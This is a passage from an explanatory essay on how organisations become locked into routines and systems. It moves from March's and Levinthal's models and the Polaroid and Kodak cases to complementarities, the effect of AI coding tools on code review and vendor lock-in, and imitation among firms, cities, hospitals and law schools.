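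Newcomers can supply the missing disagreement. When socialisation was fast, moderate staff turnover improved the code, even though recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. Experienced staff mostly knew what the code already contained, but recruits were occasionally right where it was wrong. Turnover mattered even more when the facts changed. March gave each fact a 2 per cent chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell to the level of chance, because everybody agreed and nobody noticed the changes. With a tenth of the staff leaving each period, the code remained moderately accurate. This worked because March chose recruits without regard to the code. An organisation that hires people who already share its beliefs would lose much of the benefit.

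The simulation's result depends largely on the assumption that people never test their beliefs against the facts. A real claims handler who skips a site visit may find out within weeks that the claim was fraudulent. The result therefore applies best to beliefs that people seldom test in their daily work, such as which rejected applicants would have done well.

### Stuck on a local peak

A team can also keep an inferior method because the team improves one thing at a time. Levinthal (1997) modelled this in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, using a type of model biologists had developed to study evolution. It represents an organisation as a list of features, each with two possible settings. How much a feature contributes to performance depends on its own setting and those of some other features. The modeller draws these contributions at random and averages them to get the organisation's performance.

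The organisation then searches by changing one feature at a time, keeping each change that improves performance and reversing the others. It stops at a local peak, where no single change would help, although changing several features at once may lead to a better combination. If the features do not affect one another, there is only one peak and the search always finds it. The more they interact, the more peaks there are, and modellers call a landscape with many peaks rugged.

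Suppose the claims team passes each claim between specialists, trains each person in one step, and sets targets for the number of steps completed. It could instead have one person handle each claim from start to finish, train everyone in all the steps, and set targets for the number of claims settled.

| Changes made | Claims settled per week |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Whole claims | 50 |
| Broad training | 64 |
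| New targets | 66 |
| Whole claims and broad training | 68 |
| Whole claims and new targets | 55 |
| Broad training and new targets | 62 |
| All three | 90 |

Each change on its own makes the team slower. If people handle whole claims without further training, they have to do work they don't understand. If the team only broadens its training, it loses working time to teach skills that nobody uses. Two changes together also leave the team worse off, and only all three bring it to 90. A manager who tests each change separately, as careful managers often do, would correctly record three failures and keep the old system.

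If the claims team always makes the single change that helps most, the result depends on where it starts. It ends up settling 70 claims a week if it starts with none or one of the new features, and 90 if it starts with two or three. Similarly, Levinthal found that an organisation's form at its founding had a lasting effect when the landscape had several peaks. This dependence on the starting point differs from a competency trap, because the team that ends up at 70 would do so however little it had practised.

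Levinthal also changed the environment, which moves the peaks. Organisations whose features interacted strongly failed at high rates, and survival among them was strongly associated with a successful "reorientation", meaning a change of many features together. Organisations whose features interacted less could adapt step by step and depended less on reorientation.

Real managers can foresee more than the model's searchers can. A manager who understands why step targets and specialists go together can plan all three changes without trying them one by one, or can copy a firm that has already made them. The model can't be used to estimate how rugged real work is, because the modeller chooses how strongly the features interact. In the claims example, one manager controls all three features, so changing them together is easier than it would be across several departments.

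### Polaroid and other firms

*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000), the best-known field study of such persistence, examines how Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras, responded to digital photography. Gavetti later retold the story in the Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. Polaroid sold cameras at or below cost and earned its profit on film. By 1993, its engineers had a working megapixel camera for consumers, arguably the first of its kind. Senior managers believed that the money in photography came from film and paper, which the new camera didn't need. They overruled the digital group, which moved on to a digital X-ray machine that failed. Polaroid declared bankruptcy in 2001.

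Polaroid had invested heavily in digital imaging. *Polaroid*, Davies's lecture notes for an MIT course, draws on the study and reports that the technology took more than 40 per cent of research spending by 1989 and 66 per cent by 1996. Yet the company's PDC-2000 digital camera came out only in 1996, at about $3,000 to $5,000, and established products still brought in over 90 per cent of revenue in 1997. Polaroid had little warning from its sales, which fell by only 7 per cent between 1994 and 1997, from $2.31 billion to $2.15 billion, according to the company profile *Polaroid Corporation*, although a profit of $117 million became a loss of $127 million.

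Polaroid is an imperfect example of a competency trap, because its engineers had worked with the new technology for over a decade. But the company had no practice at making money from cameras, and its managers had learned from decades of success with film not to try. Gavetti calls this cognitive inertia. The managers may have been right, though, that cameras alone could not support the company. There is no way to know how Polaroid would have done if it had put its 1993 prototype on sale.

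The case of Kodak, which Sydow and colleagues cite alongside Polaroid, can be interpreted in more than one way. In *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, Vinokurova (2023) examined internal documents, speeches, reports and an employee newspaper covering about half a century and found little evidence of inertia. Kodak invested heavily in research, sold several digital products, bought firms with promising technology, and ran separate business units for digital work from the 1980s, but it still went bankrupt. Bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that a firm kept to its routines, because a firm can also try hard to change and fail.

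Case studies of this kind can show what people knew, what they tried and who stopped them. A single case can also refute a general claim. Polaroid, for example, disproves the claim that established firms fail only because they cannot build the new product. But to learn how often success leads firms to keep methods that have become harmful, researchers would also need to study firms that kept their old methods and prospered, and firms that dropped theirs and failed.

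*The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) combined a ten-year study of the airline and trucking industries with a laboratory study. In both, greater past success led to more persistence with the same strategy after a radical change in the environment, and this persistence reduced performance. The agreement between company records and laboratory results makes the finding more convincing than either would alone. However, the finding applies to radical change and does not show that persistence is harmful in ordinary years.

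Most case studies begin after the outcome is known, which makes it easy to see every earlier step as leading there. Todea (2026), in *Organizational Path Dependence in the Light of Practices*, tried to avoid this by observing a multinational logistics and storage company while it reorganised under a new chief executive. She spent September to December 2024 at its Rotterdam headquarters, conducted twenty interviews and had more than fifty informal conversations. She found that people learned by repeatedly describing a problem, trying something new and questioning the result. The questioning kept the emerging routine open to change, even as repetition made it more stable. She concludes that lock-in comes in degrees and has no clear starting point.

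Todea's four-month study of one company can show how a routine begins, but not whether it will later lock anyone in. She also set out to trace the four mechanisms that Sydow and colleagues had named, so finding them is not an independent test of their theory.

### Ordinary reasons to keep a routine

Routines save time and let colleagues know what to expect from one another, which is enough to explain why most of them persist, even without lock-in. If the claims team spent five minutes deciding how to approach each of its 80 weekly claims, it would lose nearly seven hours a week.

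Routines also make work more reliable. March notes that as people standardise their work and learn techniques, both the time it takes and its quality vary less. Suppose a team's monthly score averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and a routine changes these to 105 and 5. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance of a month below 80 falls from 2.3 per cent to almost zero, and the chance of a month above 120 falls from 2.3 to 0.1 per cent. This change should suit an insurer paying claims, but it is less useful where only the best of many competitors wins. March expected computer analysis to have the same drawback in many cases, because it would make decisions more reliable faster than it improved their average results.

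Constant experimenting can also hold a team back. If the claims team replaced its method every ten weeks with one that started at 40 claims a week and improved by two a week, it would average 49 and never reach the 80 it could have reached by keeping the same method. March warns that organisations that only explore end up with many undeveloped ideas and little they do well.

A team also cannot know in advance how good a new method will become. Suppose the practised claims team thinks the new method will level off either at 120, as before, or at only 60. If it levels off at 60, a team that tries it for 21 weeks and then goes back will complete 530 fewer claims, assuming that nobody's skill in the old method has faded. If it levels off at 120, the team will gain a net 440 claims over one year or 2,520 over two. The trial is therefore worth making over one year only if the team thinks success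 is at least 55 per cent likely, but over two years 18 per cent is enough. A team that expects its work to change within the year can reasonably refuse a trial that a team expecting to do the same work for longer ought to make.

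## How departments come to depend on one another's changes

The claims team in the last example could change its workflow, training and targets together because one manager controlled all three. When different departments control them, each department may have good reason to wait for the others to change first. Economists analyse this problem through complementarity, the same relationship that linked hiring by score with paying by score.

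### Two departments and four numbers

Suppose the insurer's claims department sends finance a list of approved payments every Friday, and finance pays them all at once. Under a new system, claims would enter each payment in a shared database as soon as it was approved, and finance would pay from the database every day. If only claims switches, finance staff have to copy the database into a list by hand. If only finance switches, its staff have to type each Friday's list into the database. The table gives each arrangement's value to the company in thousands of pounds a week.

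| | Finance on the old system | Finance on the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on the old system | 10 | 6 |
| Claims on the new system | 6 | 14 |

If either department tries a change alone, the value falls from 10 to 6, so each has a reason to keep the Friday list, even though changing together would raise the value to 14.

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the theory behind this example in a series of papers from 1990. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call activities complements if doing more of some of them raises the return to doing more of the others. Let f(claims, finance) be the value to the company, with 0 for the old system and 1 for the new. The two changes are complements if

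f(1,0) − f(0,0) ≤ f(1,1) − f(0,1).

The left side is the company's gain when claims switches and finance does not, 6 − 10 = −4. The right side is its gain when claims switches after finance has already done so, 14 − 6 = 8. Mathematicians call a function with this property supermodular. The definition applies to all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to keep a Friday list, as well as to quantities that change gradually.

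Complementary changes produce a deadlock only if a mixture of old and new is worse than the old system. Suppose a programmer writes a converter that turns database entries into the Friday list and back, so that a mixed arrangement is worth 11 instead of 6. The changes are still complements, because the first adds 1 and the second adds 3, but now either department can switch alone and show a gain. Milgrom and Roberts warn that a model with just two options for each choice may leave out an alternative that would change the conclusion, and the converter is such an alternative.

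Without a converter, the departments have to switch together. If both managers care about the company's result, the claims manager should switch if finance seems more than one-third likely to switch too, so a believable promise from finance may be enough. An executive in charge of both departments can also order the change. *Complementaries in the Age of the App* (Organizations and Markets, 2012) quotes Milgrom and Roberts as saying that central direction may be important for changing such systems.

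An order may still fail, because departments rarely finish on the same day. If claims switches now and finance follows ten weeks later, the company loses £40,000 before it gains anything, and needs another ten weeks to recover it. Anyone reviewing the change in week eight would see a £32,000 loss and no benefit. Milgrom and Roberts argue that reformers often have to proceed piece by piece, and may abandon a plan that would have worked because they see performance fall.

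They use this argument to explain why foreign firms that copied single Japanese management practices were often disappointed, while some that copied many at once did well. Their essay interprets Japan's experience and doesn't test the theory against other explanations. For instance, the firms that copied many practices may already have been better managed.

### Why leaving gets harder

The four numbers in the table do not depend on time. A company that has used the Friday list for ten years faces the same loss from a partial change, and the same gain from a full one, as a company in its first year. Complementarity can therefore keep a system in place without making it harder to leave over time, so complementarity alone does not meet Sydow and colleagues' definition of path dependence.

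Complementarity can even speed up change. Milgrom and Roberts show that when circumstances start to favour one of several complementary activities, it becomes worthwhile to do more of all of them, because each increase raises the return on the others. If customers began to demand payment within a day, the insurer would have a stronger reason to change both departments.

A shared system gets harder to leave as people build more things on it. An auditor writes a report that uses the Friday list, the treasury plans its cash around Friday's total, and the call centre hires someone to answer questions about late payments every Monday. Suppose each item costs £15,000 to rebuild for the new system, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being ready on the agreed date, independently of the others. The full change still gains £4,000 a week.

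| Items that depend on the Friday list | Cost of rebuilding them | Weeks needed to recover the cost | Chance that all are ready on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £30,000 | 7.5 | 90% |
| 10 | £150,000 | 37.5 | 60% |
| 40 | £600,000 | 150 | 13% |

With two items, the insurer recovers the cost in about two months. With forty, recovery takes almost three years, and the company will probably have to delay the change or run part of it by hand. The people who built the forty items acted reasonably. The auditor's report may save far more than it cost, and the auditor does not pay to rebuild it. Each item is a local optimisation that raises the switching cost for everyone else. In a similar way, the extra-long working hours that Blagoev and Schreyögg studied became harder to shorten.

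Local variation can have the same effect. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing* describes a professional-services firm in more than 170 countries that had dozens of regional versions of a supposedly single process. The article it draws on, by Lakhani, Spataro and Stave, calls such accumulated workflows "process debt" and argues that they keep firms from extending successful AI trials to the whole company. Spataro is a marketing executive at Microsoft, which sells AI to such firms, so he has a commercial reason to blame customers' processes rather than the product. But the example shows how many separate changes one standard system may require.

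A company can limit the growth of these dependencies. If every report reads from a fixed interface, programmers can replace the system behind it without rebuilding the reports. Building the interface costs money at the start, when there are few reports and the benefit is hard to see. The company also has to keep the interface stable, and it may eventually become the part that nobody can change.

### Electric motors in steam factories

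Factories had a similar problem when electric power arrived. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compares the disappointing early effect of computers on productivity with that of electricity a century before. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, History News Network's retelling of David's argument. The large gains in American manufacturing came only in the 1920s.

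In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand within reach of the belts, and many factories had several floors so that the machines could be close to the engine. Factory owners often began electrifying by using electric motors to turn the existing shafts, which changed the source of power but not the building, the layout or the order of work.

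The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. An owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up a lighter single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this required a new layout, often a new building, and people who knew how to design and run such a factory. An owner with a sound steam-era building would have had to scrap it to get the full benefit, so it was often sensible to wait. Faster Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* adds that a new technology can seem to lower productivity at first, because firms are spending on equipment and learning that don't yet increase output.

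Electrification is a case of long delay rather than permanent lock-in, because factories eventually reorganised. Electricity became cheaper and motors improved over the same decades, so the history cannot show how much of the delay came from the need to change everything together. It does show that a firm can buy better technology and still get little from it for years.

### How much of a faster step reaches the user

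AI tools that write code are a recent example that researchers can measure at several stages. Programmers record changes in batches called commits. They submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues normally check before merging it into the program. Eventually they publish a new version, called a release.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week of the previous year. They used the previous year because many apparent non-users in the year of adoption may have been using AI privately.

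Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180 per cent more commits and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases. The gap between code written and software released was especially wide for agents that write code while the developer watches. These agents increased lines written by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent.

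Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly output responds to a small increase from the previous stage, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily that increase can replace human effort. The estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Because σ is this low, having more code to review does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

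If θ is, for example, 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, which is the maximum. After a second stage of the same kind, the gain is at most 10 per cent. The limit rises only if people at the later stages also become more productive, or if AI takes over some of their work.

The developers in the study chose whether to adopt the tools, so differences that the matching missed could have affected the results. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools, supplied some of the data. The study leaves out most software that companies write for internal use, and counting releases misses any improvement in what each one contains. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one marketplace. Total use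 of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one mid-sized software firm, whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

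The figure of 2.09 covers the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, and it includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of adoption of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

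The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in repositories, or code collections, created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. Older code usually has more built around it, which could explain the difference. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

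### Where the bottleneck goes

Suppose a company writes 100 changes a week and can review 110. If AI doubles the number written to 200, the review queue grows by 90 a week and reaches 900 after ten weeks. The company now has a strong reason to speed up review, which nobody had complained about before. If review then exceeds the 130 changes a week that its testers can handle, testing becomes the next bottleneck.

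Something like this happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company turned to automated review, and the share of pull requests reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

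Fast writing and automated review had become complementary. Human reviewers were already covering about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, and would have had to cover roughly 30 per cent more to restore the old share. Restoring that share would have meant slowing down the writing, finding more reviewers, or both. The target counted merged pull requests, so a manager who looked only at that number would have seen the gain but not the change in review.

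A sudden collapse in quality is unlikely, because developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-authored changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. Quality may still have fallen, since these measures can miss code that is hard to maintain and defects that take longer to appear.

Evidence on the burden of reviewing AI-written code is also mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds at their company, but AI-authored changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also reports that developers at Google used machine-generated edits to deal with 7.5 per cent of reviewers' comments. This is a small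 example of the next step, using AI to help answer the reviews that faster coding has made necessary.

### Software debt

Code that works today can still be hard to change later. Programmers call the extra future work software debt, or technical debt. A programmer who copies the same payment rule into six places may finish a day early, but whoever changes the rule next year has to find all six. Taking on this debt can be sensible if the company needs the program quickly, but it becomes harder to manage when nobody records it or when the people who understood the shortcut have left.

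AI can add to the debt simply by making code easier to produce. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites a study of 304,362 AI-generated commits in 6,275 GitHub repositories. The researchers found that these commits had introduced 484,606 issues. About 89 per cent were "code smells", patterns such as duplicated code that do not necessarily cause errors but make later work harder. Of the issues they tracked, 24.2 per cent were still present in the latest version they examined. The study's figures do not include a comparison with human programmers, who also introduce code smells, so we cannot conclude from them that AI makes the average piece of code worse.

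Technical debt raises the cost of changing each item that depends on a shared system. If poor code doubled the cost of rebuilding each of the insurer's forty items, the total would rise from £600,000 to £1.2 million, and recovering it would take nearly six years instead of about three. But AI could also lower the cost of rebuilding by helping to port old code quickly.

### Lock-in to the means of producing software

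Schieferdecker argues that AI is extending lock-in from the software an organisation runs to the way it produces software. Organisations could already become dependent on a particular program or on the company that hosts their computers. In what she calls software production lock-in, they also come to depend on a particular AI model or platform to make and change programs.

Suppose the insurer uses AI agents to maintain its claims software. Over two years, its programmers write instructions that suit one vendor's model, connect the agents to company records through that vendor's interface, and store explanations of the code in the vendor's format. The insurer owns all the code and can move it to another host, but if it changes vendors, it may have to rebuild the instructions, connections and explanations it relies on to modify that code. Each new agent adds to what the insurer would have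 to rebuild, just as each new report added to what depended on the Friday list.

Schieferdecker presents this as a conceptual argument and does not measure how often it happens or what it costs. She draws on research into cloud computing, where proprietary interfaces and poor portability have made it hard for customers to leave a provider. The comparison is reasonable for stored data and special interfaces but weaker for the models, because several vendors sell models that accept instructions in ordinary language and write the same programming languages.

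During the study by He and colleagues, the company switched its main AI coding tool from Cursor to Claude Code. It introduced Claude Code around mid-2025 and stopped using Cursor in February 2026, and output per developer continued to rise. This is evidence against strong lock-in to a single coding tool, at least at an early stage. But the company had generous budgets and ran both tools side by side for months, and the researchers did not measure the cost of switching. A company with two years of specialised agents and stored explanations might find switching much harder.

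A company can change vendors more easily if it keeps its tests, instructions and records independent of the current one. Schieferdecker lists evaluation procedures among the things that can tie an organisation to one model, and the insurer's tests do this if they work only on one vendor's platform. If the tests can run on any model's code, the insurer can check within days whether a new model does the job. Instructions in plain text and records in an open format also help, although somebody still has to adjust them.

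A company that can swap one model for another may still depend on AI. By the end of He and colleagues' study, about 90 per cent of pull requests at the company they studied were labelled as AI-authored. Competition between vendors could protect such a company from high prices or a bad supplier, but it would not provide enough programmers and reviewers to handle the same volume of work by hand.

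## How an advantage becomes a requirement

A company that depends on AI to write its software could decide to produce less and go back to writing it by hand. Whether it would lose customers by doing so depends largely on its competitors. A method that gave its first user an advantage can become one every firm needs just to keep its customers, even if all the firms would earn more with none of them using it.

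### When both firms adopt and both earn less

Suppose two insurers compete for the same customers, and each can buy software that adjusts its advertising every hour. The table gives one insurer's yearly profit in millions of pounds. The figures are the same for the other insurer.

| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer does not adopt | 10 | 7 |
| Insurer adopts | 12 | 9 |

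If its rival has not bought the software, an insurer can raise its profit from 10 to 12 by buying it. If the rival has bought it, the insurer can raise its profit from 7 to 9 by doing the same. Buying is more profitable in both cases, so both insurers buy, and each ends up with a profit of 9 instead of its original 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people also use the term to describe arms races and competition between AI developers.

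A finance director would correctly calculate a gain of £2 million from buying the software, whether she did so before or after the rival bought it. But once the rival had it, the gain would only recover part of a loss instead of giving her company an advantage.

Neither insurer gains by then giving up the software alone, because its profit would fall from 9 to 7 while its rival's rose to 12. A promise to give it up together doesn't solve the problem either, because an insurer that is certain its rival will do so earns 12 by keeping its own software and 10 by giving it up. With the Friday payment list, by contrast, each department wanted to switch if it trusted the other to do the same.

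The insurers might still keep an agreement not to adopt the software if they expect to compete for many years. Suppose each goes without the software until the other adopts it, then adopts it permanently. Breaking the agreement earns a firm an extra 2 this year but costs it 1 in every later year. If the firm values next year's profit at a fraction d of this year's, the later losses are worth d/(1 − d) today, which exceeds 2 when d is above two-thirds. A firm that discounts at 5 per cent a year has a d of about 0.95, so it should keep to the agreement. But this requires each firm to notice quickly when the other adopts, which is much harder with fifty firms than with two. Competition law may also forbid the agreement.

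The outcome is the same whichever insurer buys first, so this is lock-in without path dependence. The table leaves out customers. If the software only helps each insurer win back customers from the other, the £2 million the two firms lose between them is wasted. If they earn less because competition has cut premiums by £5 million, customers gain more than the firms lose.

### The agricultural treadmill

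In his 1958 book *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality*, the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a case in which customers gain, which he called the agricultural treadmill. Suppose a new variety of wheat lowers the cost of growing a tonne from £180 to £160.

| | Price per tonne | Profit with the new variety | Profit with the old variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone adopts | £200 | – | £20 |
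| A few farmers have adopted | £200 | £40 | £20 |
| Nearly all have adopted | £180 | £20 | £0 |

The first farmers to adopt double their profit from £20 to £40 a tonne, because they grow too little to affect the market price. As others follow, total output rises and the price falls. It can fall steeply, since people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Farmers who adopt late do so to stay in business, and those who cannot adopt may have to give up farming. The profit of the farmers who remain is back to £20 a tonne, and buyers pay £20 a tonne less than they did at the start.

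A farmer who went back to the old variety would make nothing, so the new one has become a requirement. But wheat now costs less to grow, so there is no general reason to want every farmer to go back. Sydow and colleagues insist that anyone claiming inefficiency must say who is worse off. A study of farm incomes would show early gains that disappeared, but it would miss the lasting benefit to household budgets. Shoppers' savings do not undo the loss to farmers who lost their living.

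The treadmill depends on a method that actually cuts costs and on competition that forces sellers to pass the savings on to buyers. City governments and many hospitals face less competitive pressure, but they also copy one another.

### Imitation and legitimacy

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, argue that the state and the professions have replaced the market as the main force making organisations alike. Organisations in an established field become more similar as each tries to change itself for good reasons. DiMaggio and Powell describe three pressures that produce this result.

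Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations a firm depends on. If a regulator asks insurers to document how they rank job applicants, an insurer that uses numerical scores can answer more easily than one whose managers rely on interviews. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. A hiring team that cannot tell which method finds the best staff may copy a successful competitor, since nobody will blame it for using the method everyone else uses. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Personnel managers who took similar courses and belong to the same associations tend to bring similar ideas of good practice to every firm they join.

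If this account is right, organisations will copy one another more when their goals are vague or when they don't understand which methods produce which results. They will also become more alike when they depend on the same source of money. But similarity alone does not show that any of these pressures caused it. Fifty firms may use the same software because they copied one another, or because each tested it and found that it worked.

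Similarity between firms does not establish path dependence either. Sydow and colleagues point out that theories of this kind explain how a practice becomes stable and taken for granted, but not how each use of a practice reinforces the next. A law requiring every firm to adopt a system on the same day would make them alike without any such feedback. Imitation fits their definition of path dependence only if each adoption increases the pressure on firms that have not adopted.

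A law can create pressure to adopt a practice without prescribing it. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman examined the personnel practices of 52 American organisations. She concluded that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, which led organisations to introduce formal grievance procedures for non-union staff. Employers could point to these procedures as evidence of fairness, so once many had them, those without would have found it harder to defend how they treated staff.

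### Early and late adopters

If early adopters take up a practice to solve a problem and later adopters do so to look respectable, the two groups should differ. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker tested this in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983) by studying American cities' adoption of civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. These rules required officials to hire on merit, usually by examination, instead of giving jobs to political supporters.

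Cities adopted civil service rules quickly where the state ordered them to. Elsewhere, the rules spread gradually. Before 1915, a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt them, which suggests early adopters were dealing with particular local problems. Later, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker inferred that people had come to expect the rules of a proper city government, so cities adopted them whether or not they had the original problems.

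This change could also have happened because the cities most in need of reform adopted early and dropped out of the comparison. Suppose 50 cities have serious problems with political appointments and 50 do not, and that the chance of adopting each year is 20 per cent for the first group and 5 per cent for the second. After fifteen years, about 23 of the untroubled cities would still lack the rules, but fewer than two of the troubled ones would. A troubled city without the rules would still be four times as likely to adopt them in any given year, but researchers would have almost none left to observe.

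Tolbert and Zucker may also have missed some characteristics that mattered. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* analysed when 252 cities adopted merit systems between 1900 and 1940. State factors, such as home rule, and city factors, such as size, election rules and the share of foreign-born residents, largely determined where and when reform occurred. These years include some early adoptions, so the result does not directly contradict Tolbert and Zucker, but it makes it less likely that late adopters were simply following fashion.

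Late adopters may also have copied the rules because they worked. Aneja and Xu (2023) studied the US Post Office in more than 2,300 cities between 1875 and 1905, as the Pendleton Act gradually extended merit hiring to more of its offices. The reform reduced delivery errors and raised productivity, especially in election years, when it prevented some of the usual staff turnover. According to research published by the Cato Institute, the same act brought employees with better professional backgrounds into the Customs Service, which then collected more than half of federal revenue, and reduced turnover there, but did not make revenue collection more cost-effective. Both studies cover federal offices, so they don't settle whether late-adopting cities benefited, but they do show that a widespread practice can help in one place and make little difference in another.

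Civil service rules eventually became a legal requirement. In 1939, Congress amended the Social Security Act to require state and local governments to use merit systems for employees who administered money for social security, health or unemployment compensation. Many governments probably adopted civil service rules from 1940 onwards to comply, and cities that adopted them rarely abolished them.

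In *Customization or Conformity?*, James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell (1997) used surveys and records from more than 2,700 American hospitals to study total quality management, a set of methods in which staff measure their own work and look for ways to improve it. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to introduce the standard version, which brought them legitimacy rather than efficiency.

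This is more informative than adoption dates alone, because two hospitals can adopt programmes with the same name and do different things. The difference in results could still have other causes. Hospitals with capable managers may have adopted sooner, adapted the methods better and been more efficient for unrelated reasons. Legitimacy is also valuable, since a hospital may lose patients and funders who distrust it. A late adopter could therefore have decided sensibly even if the programme did not make it more efficient, just as the second insurer was right to buy the advertising software.

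### Expectations about other people's expectations

Under adaptive expectations, people adopt what they expect others to adopt, which can make those expectations come true. Sydow and colleagues give the example of so-called best practices, which managers often take up because they think other managers will. If enough managers do this, the practice spreads as they expected, even if the first few chose it on hearsay.

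Expectations can also create the evidence that seems to support them. Sydow and colleagues cite the management writer Douglas McGregor, whose "Theory X" describes managers who believe that employees dislike responsibility and work only for money. These managers impose strict controls, and the employees respond by becoming passive. The managers take this as proof and tighten the controls further. The cycle can continue even if neither side gains from it.

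Published measurements can strengthen this mechanism by giving everybody the same expectation. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder examined how American law schools responded to the annual rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. They interviewed people at the schools and found that the rankings changed the schools they were supposed to measure.

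Each ranking influenced the next in two ways. First, the magazine asked academics, lawyers and judges to rate law schools, and many knew little about most of the schools on the list. Some relied on earlier rankings, so last year's position influenced this year's reputation score. Second, strong students preferred highly ranked schools, partly because they expected employers to do the same, and new students' test scores counted towards the next ranking. A small chance fall in rank could therefore leave a school with weaker students and a worse reputation a few years later.

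Schools responded by spending more on marketing and on scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some moved students with lower scores into part-time courses, where scores did not count towards the rankings at the time. A dean who thought the rankings misleading still had reason to do these things, because applicants would respond to a fall in rank. In this respect, deans were in the same position as the two insurers. If every school offers larger scholarships to the same applicants, the schools' average rank cannot improve.

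The interviews are good evidence of what staff paid attention to and how they explained their decisions, but weaker evidence of how much difference the rankings made, since law schools also competed for students before the rankings existed. Applicants may also have benefited from easier comparisons between schools. Still, the pattern is consistent with the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues, in which visitors who saw how often others had downloaded a song made different choices from visitors who did not.

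### Job applications after ChatGPT

AI has recently changed what employers can infer from a well-written application. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal can reveal ability if less able people find it harder to produce. A letter tailored to a job advertisement takes time to write, and a worker who suits the job has more reason to spend that time. If software can write the letter in seconds, unsuitable applicants can send one just as easily.

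In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application contained a price and a short proposal. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they responded to the specific job. The researchers then removed the points for tailoring from proposals that a worker had copied almost unchanged from another application.

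| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect as a better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The later figures in the last two rows come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024. A "better proposal" is one that scores one standard deviation higher. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, scored 11.9 on average. The proposals had higher scores than before, but employers gave them less weight.

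Employers had good reason to do so. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application usually wrote a better proposal, and hired workers with better proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT, a proposal's score no longer predicted the rating. The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted it nearly as well as before, but employers cannot see that time. Among proposals written with the website's tool, those that took longer had lower scores.

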